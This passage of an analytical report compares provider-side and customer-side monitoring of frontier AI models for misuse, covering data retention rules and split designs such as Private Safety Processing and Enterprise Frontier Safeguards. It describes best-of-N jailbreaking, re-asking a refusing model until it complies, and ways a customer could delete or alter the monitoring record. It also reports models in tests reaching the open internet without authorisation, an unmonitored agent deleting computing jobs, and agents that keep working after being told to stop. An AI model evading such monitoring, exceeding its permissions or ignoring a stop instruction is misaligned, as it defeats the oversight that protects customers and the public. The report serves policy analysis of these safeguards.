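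This is a good reason to have the customer review flags, but a much weaker reason to rely on the customer's filters, because they have no more information about her project than a provider's classifier does. The customer has an advantage only once a person investigates the flag, and Anthropic agrees that such a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

Context can also mislead a reviewer. A toxicologist who wanted to poison someone could explain almost any question as part of her job. A reviewer who knows and likes her might accept an explanation that a stranger would check.

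Providers have different context because they can compare activity across customers. The bank cannot know that somebody at another company asked the other half of a question. It may also be slow to recognise a new jailbreak that the provider has already seen elsewhere.

A customer can share some of what it knows with the provider in advance. AWS tells customers that model developers will grant exceptions to some of their usage restrictions, and Anthropic gives approved biology researchers access to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed. A drug company could get fewer false positives for its toxicologists this way without asking the provider to stop monitoring them.

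### Identity, discipline and responsibility

A provider can block a request or close an account, but the bank can identify the employee, take away their access to everything else, question their colleagues, and dismiss them or call the police. Many companies already have teams that watch for insider risk. Anthropic's customers told the company that they had long done this monitoring and now wanted help extending it to AI agents.

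Some providers' terms already make the customer responsible, as OpenAI's do for customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. Cloud hosts have a broader principle called shared responsibility, under which the host secures its infrastructure and the customer is responsible for how it configures the service. On this view, a bank that chooses its own permissions, filters and logs should also be the one to deal with misuse by its staff.

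Securosis accepts the principle, but its example shows that customers can't take much responsibility for a setting they haven't heard of. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, anyone with the right key could turn on data sharing for a whole AWS account with one command. AWS published the instructions for sharing data at launch but didn't publish the policy for blocking it until later. The command also went through the newer "mantle" endpoint, which many companies' security tools did not monitor.

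A customer can be responsible for its users without being the only one who monitors them. OpenAI's terms give customers this responsibility, but real-time classifiers usually still run under zero data retention (ZDR), so OpenAI hasn't left detection entirely to its customers.

The bank's power to discipline people is useful once someone has noticed a problem, but it doesn't matter much who noticed. If OpenAI sends the bank an alert with a code for the user, the bank can investigate that employee just as it would after an alert from its own system. The bank also can't discipline someone who steals a key, though it can cancel the key. If its directors approved the misuse, there may be nobody at the bank willing to act.

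### A store of prompts as a target

A provider's stored prompts are attractive to thieves because they may contain passwords, source code and business plans from thousands of companies. A recent experiment by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, suggests that the risk of theft is realistic. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the researchers put bait into about two million prompts and found three breaches at AI providers, along with services that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

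The bait included AWS keys, passwords and web addresses that existed nowhere else, so any later use of one revealed which route had leaked it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, says the experiment ran from July through November 2026 and the first break-in happened in mid-July. None of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. According to McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, attackers tried some of the stolen AWS keys within hours, and one AI lab opened secret links from roughly two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many model hosts, responded by removing three providers and making 125 endpoints ineligible for ZDR.

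This is strong evidence against trusting every company that handles a prompt, but weaker evidence against monitoring by a major provider. Many of the prompts passed through routers and resellers, and McDaniel notes that a privacy setting bound only the first company in the chain. A bank that contracts directly with AWS has a much shorter chain. If an intruder inside a model host copied prompts as they arrived, deleting them afterwards wouldn't help. McDaniel mainly advises removing secrets before sending a prompt, and his employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that do this.

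Courts and police can demand stored prompts too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually seek it. The group wants AI companies to minimise the data that police can reach. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* discusses a possible "reverse-prompt" warrant, which would ask a provider to identify anyone who had entered a particular prompt. Such a warrant could expose many customers at once if the provider held all their text, whereas a log kept by a bank would expose only that bank.

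A promise to delete prompts after 30 days may not be enough to protect them. In a text reposted by Currier (2025), EFF's Tori Noble criticised a court order, issued in a copyright lawsuit, that stopped ChatGPT users from deleting their conversations. Securosis adds that prompts shared with Anthropic, a US company, fall under the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

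However, a customer that wants to investigate misuse also needs to store prompts. Its log could be less secure than the provider's, and a court can order the customer to hand it over. WilmerHale warns that investigators may ask for the query logs and audit trails that AI review tools create.

Companies may also find it hard to keep no records. On 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's choice of zero data retention (ZDR) was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company had kept other evidence. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the guidance creates no new legal obligations. Even so, a company that tells its provider to delete everything now has more reason to keep its own copy.

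Moving stored data to the customer keeps one break-in from exposing thousands of companies and lets each company contest legal demands for its own data. But the provider's software could still analyse text that the customer holds. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

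### If misusers can download a model instead

The last argument is that provider monitoring inconveniences honest companies while people determined to misuse AI go elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where no provider can monitor it. On this view, a bank should not have to give up confidentiality to stop an attacker who can easily switch to such a model.

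The best recent evidence is about cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Overall, the open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

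Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently leaves out open ones.

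Open-weight models are therefore a real alternative, but a less capable one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber in October 2026. Across all capabilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

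A few months can matter a lot if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders lose some of that head start if attackers can use the closed models unnoticed through a private deployment. The gap may be especially important after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its results for GLM-5.2 don't predict whether open models will match them.

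Anthropic also reports that some attempted misuse of AI has involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which suggests that at least some misusers think closed models are worth the trouble even when open ones are available. Vetting a customer does little to stop someone who has stolen its key. And if every serious misuser would download an open model instead, the bank's own monitoring for catastrophic misuse would be pointless too. The availability of open models is therefore no reason to prefer the customer's monitoring to the provider's.

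Once an open model can do the same things as an older closed model, monitoring a bank's use of the closed model protects the public less. This suggests that providers should monitor some models more closely than others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* partly follows this logic by applying the 30-day rule only to Mythos-class models and future models with similar capabilities. But a rule based on a fixed level of capability could remain in force after open models reach that level, even though the case for it would then be weaker.

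That point is harder to predict for biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others, so its estimate of four to seven months can't show how long closed models will keep a lead in biology.

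## The case for monitoring by the provider

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing prompts and outputs for 30 days from everyone who used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts. Those customers could keep ZDR only for older models. This was the clearest rejection by any provider of the idea that customers can do the monitoring themselves, and Anthropic expected to lose business over it.

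### What Anthropic kept, and who could read it

The retention rule applied to what Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) calls Covered Models, on every platform that offered them. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. A company with zero data retention (ZDR) on Anthropic's own API could turn on retention for one workspace and leave the others unchanged. On Azure, a company with ZDR had to create a separate subscription for these models.

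By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Some customers can also manage the encryption keys and receive logs showing who looked at their data. These are sensible protections against employees snooping, but they don't help a law firm that objects to any outsider reading the file.

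Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). A filter that blocks 99% of attempts therefore does little to stop a persistent attacker unless someone notices the early failed attempts.

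But a provider can sometimes notice failed attempts without stored text. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under ZDR, and a simple count would expose an account with 200 blocked requests in one afternoon. The text matters more if the attacker uses many accounts, or if the classifiers don't flag the failed attempts. Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, support the rule better. Someone who asks how a company's network is laid out, and a week later asks for a script to copy files, may never send a request that a classifier ought to block, which would leave no flags to count.

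Anthropic gave a second reason in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's reading of that document, Anthropic had seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, staff or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. rud.is calls this the standard argument for keeping logs in any security programme. Retention therefore partly protects the customers who object to it. But a bank with its own logs might have spotted the same pattern, so these cases are better evidence for keeping records than for having Anthropic keep them.

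### The first version on Bedrock

Bedrock customers stood to lose the most because they were used to keeping their prompts from Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that the new models worked only in a retention mode called "provider_data_share", which sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for storage and possible human review. At the bottom of its launch announcement, AWS warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

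This was a particular problem for American healthcare companies, which need a contract called a business associate agreement with any firm that handles patient data for them. Many had one with AWS but now had to work out whether they also needed one with Anthropic, and whether Anthropic offered one for Bedrock. InfoQ quoted a German Reddit user who called the requirement a deal breaker. AWS later recommended separate Bedrock projects for Fable 5, so that a company could try the model while keeping its other work under zero retention.

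The models were available for only three days before AWS withdrew them on 12 June at Anthropic's request. Anthropic cited a US export-control directive. By July, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) stated that retained data would stay in AWS for Bedrock customers and with Google for Google Cloud customers.

This change weakened one of the arguments for the rule. If AWS holds the Bedrock prompts and Anthropic holds those from its own API, an attacker who uses both services leaves part of the evidence with each company. Anthropic could still learn something from shared flags or scores, but it couldn't search all the text together.

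### What a provider can do that a customer can't

Providers know far more about their models' weaknesses than a typical customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a programme that pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions on a dangerous subject. More than 100 hackers took part in an average month. Anthropic also hires firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked keys. A customer such as a bank has little reason to do this for a model it rents, and it couldn't repair the model if it found a problem.

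The provider can also improve a defence for everyone at once, whereas thousands of customers would each have to rewrite their own filters. Anthropic sends identical test prompts through AWS, Google Cloud and its own platform to check that its real-time classifiers block the same content on all three. But repairs aren't always quick. Anthropic admitted in February that it had taken longer than hoped to fix the jailbreaks its hackers and outside testers found.

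Finally, a provider can cut off a customer without the customer's consent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An alert to a laboratory won't stop such a project if the laboratory's own managers approve it.

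Most of these powers work without stored prompts, so they are good reasons for the provider to do some monitoring but don't justify overriding a ZDR contract.

A better justification is that the provider can see activity across customers. If the same unusual attack method appears in the accounts of three unrelated companies, the provider could recognise a campaign where each company would see only one odd conversation.

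There is little public evidence that the June rule has caught such a campaign. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026. All involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover, so Anthropic can find serious misuse under its ordinary arrangements. The lack of Fable cases isn't strong evidence against the rule either, because attackers may have had little access to the model, or its safeguards may have worked.

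### How Anthropic's view of offline monitoring changed

By February 2026, four months before it imposed the rule, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, at least for biological weapons, because it had not proved "actionable enough to prioritize". In May 2025, Anthropic had hoped that this monitoring would reveal which jailbreaks people were using. It had also noted that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't have to return a result while the user waits.

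Anthropic relied on real-time classifiers instead. It reasoned that making a biological weapon takes months, and that a non-expert would probably need answers to dozens of questions over several weeks or longer. The classifiers check every exchange, so the person would need a jailbreak that worked repeatedly without making the model's answers much worse.

Anthropic had estimated that highly effective jailbreaks of this kind would be publicly known on at most 10 to 20% of days. In February, it said it knew of none from at least the previous six months. It judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe with known biological or chemical weapons "very low but not negligible".

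The same assumptions could have supported more offline monitoring. Someone who asks dozens of questions over several weeks produces a lot of evidence, and Anthropic could compare those questions if it kept them. It seems to have concluded that the classifiers would stop most such people first.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions the assumption that attackers need prolonged help. An attacker who is stuck on one step might get what they need from a single conversation. If so, offline monitoring could easily come too late, and the real-time classifiers would matter even more. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it wasn't confident on this point and that its safeguards would reduce the risk by less if short conversations were enough.

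Cyberattacks probably strengthen the case for storing prompts because they are harder to block in real time than biological misuse. Anthropic can draw its biological restrictions broadly, since fairly few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and it can exempt those who do. But security engineers ask about vulnerabilities and break-in methods every day, and a classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would also block much of the engineers' work. The provider therefore has to let ambiguous requests through and look for suspicious patterns afterwards.

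Anthropic's models had also changed. Its February assessment focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Before releasing Mythos 5, it concluded that the new model was a meaningful leap in offensive cyber ability. In August, in a passage that Axios quoted, it called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Biology remained part of the argument, because a weapons project can also consist of requests that look harmless individually. But apart from best-of-N jailbreaking, the examples Anthropic gives its customers are espionage and extortion.

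The August report has no separate chapter or risk rating for cyberattacks, because they aren't among the four threat models in Anthropic's safety policy. But rud.is found that they led to more of the report's changes, including the decision on retention, than any other subject. Anthropic was asking customers to give up ZDR mainly because of a risk that it had not formally rated. A hospital weighing that risk against its patients' privacy would reasonably want to know how large Anthropic thinks the risk is.

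### Customers who declined

In its August report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could do real harm to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI instead reaffirmed ZDR. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to expose its private questions.

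The foundation's refusal affects more than Anthropic's sales, because independent tests are one way to check a provider's claims about its models. These tests lose their value if the questions leak, so a retention rule with no exception for testers can make the model harder to assess.

Customers who declined Fable 5 could stay on Opus 4.8 and keep ZDR. This may have been a disadvantage for them, but it probably didn't increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they were using a less capable model. It would be worse if they moved to an equally capable model from a provider with less monitoring. Anthropic would then lose customers without making anyone safer. Retention works best if all the leading providers require it, and Anthropic had no way to make the others do so. In September, it announced a compromise under which customers could hold the stored data themselves.

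Another objection, raised in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed the criteria for calling something "unsafe" or a "cyberattack". A customer therefore can't predict which prompts Anthropic's staff might read. Some secrecy is justified, because a precise list would tell attackers what to avoid. But Anthropic could still tell each customer how often reviewers opened that customer's conversations and what general kind of concern prompted the reviews.

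### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's own record gives customers another reason for caution. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

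Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A red-teaming job would have been enough, since red-teamers deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. No reviewer received an alert, and nobody could later find the suspicious exchanges without going back to the full transcripts.

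Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potentially dangerous as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

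This is fairly reassuring, but the review was most likely to miss the kind of attacker who Anthropic had said could have got in. A would-be attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions, and staff only sampled the transcripts of such conversations.

The gap also undermined the February assessment. Anthropic wrote then that a classifier failure would be worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such failures to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months. The company hadn't counted the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and its regular comparison of AWS, Google Cloud and its own platform didn't reveal the problem. It has since raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

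The failure affected contractors, so it doesn't show that Anthropic left customers' traffic unprotected. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi is troubled by how long these mistakes last and how many people they affect, and thinks anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers would quite likely have found a route where the classifiers weren't running. The February report focused far more on jailbreaks that get through working classifiers than on routes the classifiers don't cover.

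The same episode also supports keeping records. Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the transcripts, which it would not have kept under ZDR. However, the 30-day limit in the June rule would have preserved only the last of the eleven months, so a provider that deletes text on this schedule needs to discover its mistakes quickly.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes a search for security tests in which models had gained unauthorised internet access. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The stored transcripts let the company find out what had happened, but nobody had checked the relevant ones until then.

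Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff has also been patchy. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers this monitoring in an appendix. According to rud.is, the company's software checked 25% of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving software tools. In one case, an employee whose use Anthropic didn't log started a group of agents with their permission checks switched off. One agent deleted many computing jobs, and the company learned of it from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

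A customer shouldn't assume that a provider's monitoring is running just because the provider promised it. The setting that disables blocking should not also disable the record of flags, and someone outside the team that runs the classifiers should test them regularly. A customer's own logs can also help, because a faulty setting at Anthropic wouldn't normally switch them off.

Outside audits could check what customers can't see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Customers of other providers have no good way to tell whether those providers had fewer failures or disclosed fewer.

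## Designs that split the work between customer and provider

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which its software searches for misuse while the customer keeps the prompts and reviews the flags. Anthropic followed in September with a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

Both systems depend on someone keeping the text for a while. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, explained in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that software can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something from earlier. Under Anthropic's June rule, Anthropic or the cloud host kept the text, and the new designs let the customer keep it instead.

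### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose the bank calls a GPT model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's classifiers still check each request separately, as they do under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR). The bank also keeps the prompts and answers in storage it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert, and its staff can look up the prompts behind it. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

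OpenAI's staff don't get access to the text even after a flag. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share the relevant prompts in an appeal. The usual ZDR exception for possible child sexual abuse images still applies.

OpenAI also wants the system to detect an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. The user may have done nothing wrong in that case, but the evidence is again spread over many steps.

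OpenAI didn't define "related" in its announcement, so the software might compare one employee's prompts or the whole bank's. It also didn't say whether the software runs inside the bank's systems or sends a copy of the text to OpenAI for analysis. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail wasn't public at the time. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September. It now lists the system among its data controls and refers customers to the white paper and a separate guide for the technical requirements.

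### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic offers customers three separate options: storing the text in their own cloud account, controlling the encryption keys, and having only software review the text. A bank that chose all three, for example, would keep its prompts in its own Amazon S3 storage. Anthropic's software would scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone had stolen the bank's credentials. Any flags would go directly to the bank's staff.

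Because the options are separate, the bank needs to check which ones it has turned on. If it moved its storage but forgot to choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff might still be able to read flagged conversations. Even with every option on, a person may be allowed to read them in some cases. An endorsement in the announcement says banks helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but Anthropic doesn't list those conditions.

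Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud host for storage, reads, writes and egress (data transfer out of the host's network). The egress fees suggest that Anthropic's software doesn't always run where the text is stored, so it may copy text elsewhere for analysis. Anthropic doesn't explain this or give the length of the rolling window.

The customer also has to handle the flags. Help Net Security points out that this gives a regulated firm's security team an alert queue to staff. A large bank already has people for this, but a small law firm may have nobody who can tell a security test from an attack.

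Anthropic exaggerates when it says that EFS offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", a claim quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. EFS requires the customer to keep a copy of its prompts that a thief could steal or a court could demand, whereas under ZDR the provider keeps no prompts and the customer doesn't have to keep any either. The Stack more accurately reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can store it in their own cloud.

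EFS may not have reached many customers yet. Bonifacic reported in November that customer-held storage was available, but Anthropic still describes a phased rollout in its list of Covered Models, which includes releases from 9 November. Companies have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

### Review by the cloud host on Bedrock

On Bedrock, AWS stores the prompts to Anthropic's Fable models, runs the automated checks and has its own staff review flagged traffic. Anthropic made human review a condition of access to these models, but it doesn't receive the text.

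Customers agree to this through a retention mode. AWS ranks the modes by how much they permit:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | No retention |
| default | Whatever retention the model normally requires, without human review |
| aws_review | Retention, and review by AWS staff where the model requires it |
| provider_data_share | Formerly, sharing with the provider; AWS now treats it like aws_review |

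A model works only if the customer's mode permits at least as much as the model requires, so the bank must choose "aws_review" before it can use Fable 5. That choice doesn't affect models that require less, and AWS still keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8. An account left on "provider_data_share" can also use Fable 5, but AWS recommends switching. That seems wise, because otherwise the bank's permission would still be in effect if AWS ever resumed sharing.

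The bank can set the mode for a whole account in one region or for a single project, and the project's setting takes precedence. The bank could therefore forbid retention generally and allow review only in a project that tests Fable 5. But projects exist only on Bedrock's newer "mantle" endpoint, which the invocation log doesn't cover, so the bank would have to build its own record of what its staff typed in that project.

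AWS isn't entirely clear about how much its staff may read. It limits human review to traffic that a classifier flags, but its page on retention modes says AWS may review data "on any request". AWS also doesn't say whether it tells Anthropic how many flags it finds or what kinds. If the bank lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, AWS stores the text in whichever region processes the request. This could be a problem for a bank that has promised to keep data in one country.

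### When OpenAI keeps the text

OpenAI has two fallback modes for customers who already have ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. It can impose either one for particular models after giving the customer written notice.

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores encrypted text on infrastructure it manages. Software reviews the text, and people don't read it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI states no conditions that it must meet before imposing this mode. It limits Safety Retention, under which its staff may also read flagged text, to investigating or preventing severe risks.

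Private Retention appears to be the OpenAI-hosted version of Private Safety Processing. In August, OpenAI said customers would control the keys for this version and OpenAI staff would have no copy. The current description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys. The exception for human review required by law is hard to reconcile with the August promise, unless OpenAI can decrypt the text itself or the customer has to help decrypt it.

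OpenAI may also keep less text than the name suggests. It says it retains flagged content and a sample of requests for its Decisions and Responses APIs. A weapons project split into harmless-looking questions might produce no flags, and a sample would probably miss some of them. If OpenAI keeps only this much, the mode is poorly suited to detecting the slow, scattered misuse that Private Safety Processing is supposed to catch.

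### The arrangements compared

The table's entries for EFS apply to customers who have turned on all three options. The last row shows a temporary arrangement that Anthropic offers to some customers waiting for EFS.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | Whose software reads it | What the provider learns | Who reviews flagged text | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
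| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure | Not stated, presumably the customer | OpenAI's | Category and severity | Customer | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer, according to the August announcement; not stated now | OpenAI's | Category and severity, according to the August announcement | Customer; OpenAI only if the law requires it | OpenAI |
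| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged text | Not stated | OpenAI's | The flagged text | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Anthropic's | Not stated | Customer | Not stated |
| AWS: Fable models on Bedrock | AWS | Not stated | AWS's | No text; whether it learns of flags is not stated | AWS | AWS |
| Anthropic: temporary ZDR | Not stored | Not applicable | Real-time classifiers only | Not stated | No stored text to review | Anthropic |

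### Zero retention until the new system is ready

Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR until EFS is available to them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts this option to a customer's own internal business applications. The bank's staff assistant would qualify, but a chatbot for its account holders probably wouldn't. Companies that build products on Claude can offer it to their own business customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

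On Bedrock, this arrangement ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all Fable traffic from these customers for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS says EFS "plans to enable" customer-held storage and keys, but doesn't promise them by January. Anthropic told eligible customers they would have ZDR until EFS was ready, and gives no end date. A bank on Bedrock could start the new year with neither ZDR nor its own storage, and would then have to let AWS keep a copy of its traffic or go back to an older model.

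For now, Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to these customers. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

These customers lack the analysis of stored requests, which Anthropic described as necessary for effective detection when it announced EFS. Anthropic offers the exemption to organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make retention difficult, but those obligations are little evidence of how well an organisation protects its keys. Stolen enterprise credentials were one of the reasons Anthropic gave for storing prompts. Anthropic has probably accepted some extra risk for a few months to keep these customers, which may be reasonable but makes the rule look less essential than it suggested.

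### Withholding or altering the record

A prompt must reach the model to be answered, so real-time classifiers receive every request. The stored copy is easier to tamper with. Someone who controls the bank's storage could delete or edit a week of prompts, or withdraw the key that the provider's software needs to read them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained in its announcement what would happen if the record stopped working. The provider could stop answering the bank's requests until the record was working again, but then a storage fault would take down the bank's assistant. If the provider kept answering, anyone who could break the storage could also turn off the monitoring. Bedrock already takes the stricter approach with its retention modes, since a request to Fable 5 fails if the customer hasn't permitted retention.

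Storage settings also affect what a provider can monitor. Cloud hosts offer locks that prevent even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date, and a provider could make these a condition of access. But if the bank controls the encryption key, it could destroy the key and make the locked file unreadable. The Stack also reports that EFS customers can apply their own retention policies. If a bank deleted everything after a day, Anthropic's software would have very little to compare, so Anthropic presumably needs a minimum period, though it hasn't announced one.

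A gap in the record doesn't prove wrongdoing. The bank might have deleted a prompt because it contained a password or because a client exercised a legal right to have personal data erased. The provider would need a way to detect the gap and ask why it was there, without asking what the text said.

These problems don't arise in the same way under the less private arrangements, because AWS or OpenAI holds a copy of the text that the customer can't alter.

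### When the customer ignores a flag

Suppose the software detects that someone using the bank's account has spent a week working out how to break into a power company, and nobody at the bank opens the alert. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also learns the alert's category and severity and can itself restrict the account. On Bedrock, AWS may ask the bank to explain and can suspend access if the bank doesn't reply.

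EFS is much less clear about what happens after a flag. Anthropic writes that flags go to the customer and that "their people take it from there". It sets no deadline for a response and doesn't say whether it receives a copy of the flag. Anthropic could presumably still act on what its real-time classifiers detect, but the week-long pattern might be visible only in the stored text, and Anthropic might never hear about it. If so, how much EFS helps would depend largely on how careful the bank is.

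A simple fix would be for Anthropic to receive each alert's category and severity, as OpenAI does, and to be told whether the bank had closed it. This would reveal little about the bank's business. But the bank could close every alert without investigating, so Anthropic might also want to know why the bank closed each alert and follow up on serious or repeated cases.

OpenAI's approach gives it only a category and a severity, which are thin evidence for cutting off a company. If a drug company's toxicologists trigger a high-severity chemical weapons alert, OpenAI can't see whether they are working on a treatment for poisoning or planning to poison someone. The company can appeal by sharing the prompts, but that gives up the confidentiality it was trying to protect, and a law firm may need its client's permission to share them. OpenAI could instead ask for a signed explanation from a senior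 person at the customer, which would work for an honest mistake but not if that person was involved in the misuse.

### What "no employee reads it" does for confidentiality

Whether a split design is acceptable depends on what the customer has promised. If a rule allows only cleared staff to see information about unannounced mergers, a bank can probably comply by keeping the provider's employees away from the text and having its own cleared staff handle the flags.

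Other duties concern storage. A law firm that has promised clients no AI vendor will keep their documents would keep that promise if the text stayed in the firm's own account, but perhaps not under OpenAI's Private Retention. A firm that has promised to keep no AI prompts at all would have to renegotiate that promise even to use EFS.

For patient data, the main legal question is whether a suitable contract covers OpenAI. Customers who have signed its healthcare addendum can send patient information under both Private Retention and Safety Retention, even though OpenAI staff may read flagged text under Safety Retention. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that these designs might help companies meet privacy rules such as GDPR and HIPAA, depending on the implementation and on guidance from regulators.

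Some lawyers may also object to the purpose of the processing. The model processes a prompt to answer the customer, but monitoring software processes it again later, partly to protect other people. A contract that lets the provider use data only to deliver the service may need new wording to permit monitoring.

The alert can also reveal information. If OpenAI learns that a small law firm has triggered a severe biological weapons alert, and the firm has only one client in a related industry, OpenAI could guess whose files were involved. This reveals much less than the files themselves would, but the firm should still know about it before it agrees.

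### Using secure hardware to check both sides

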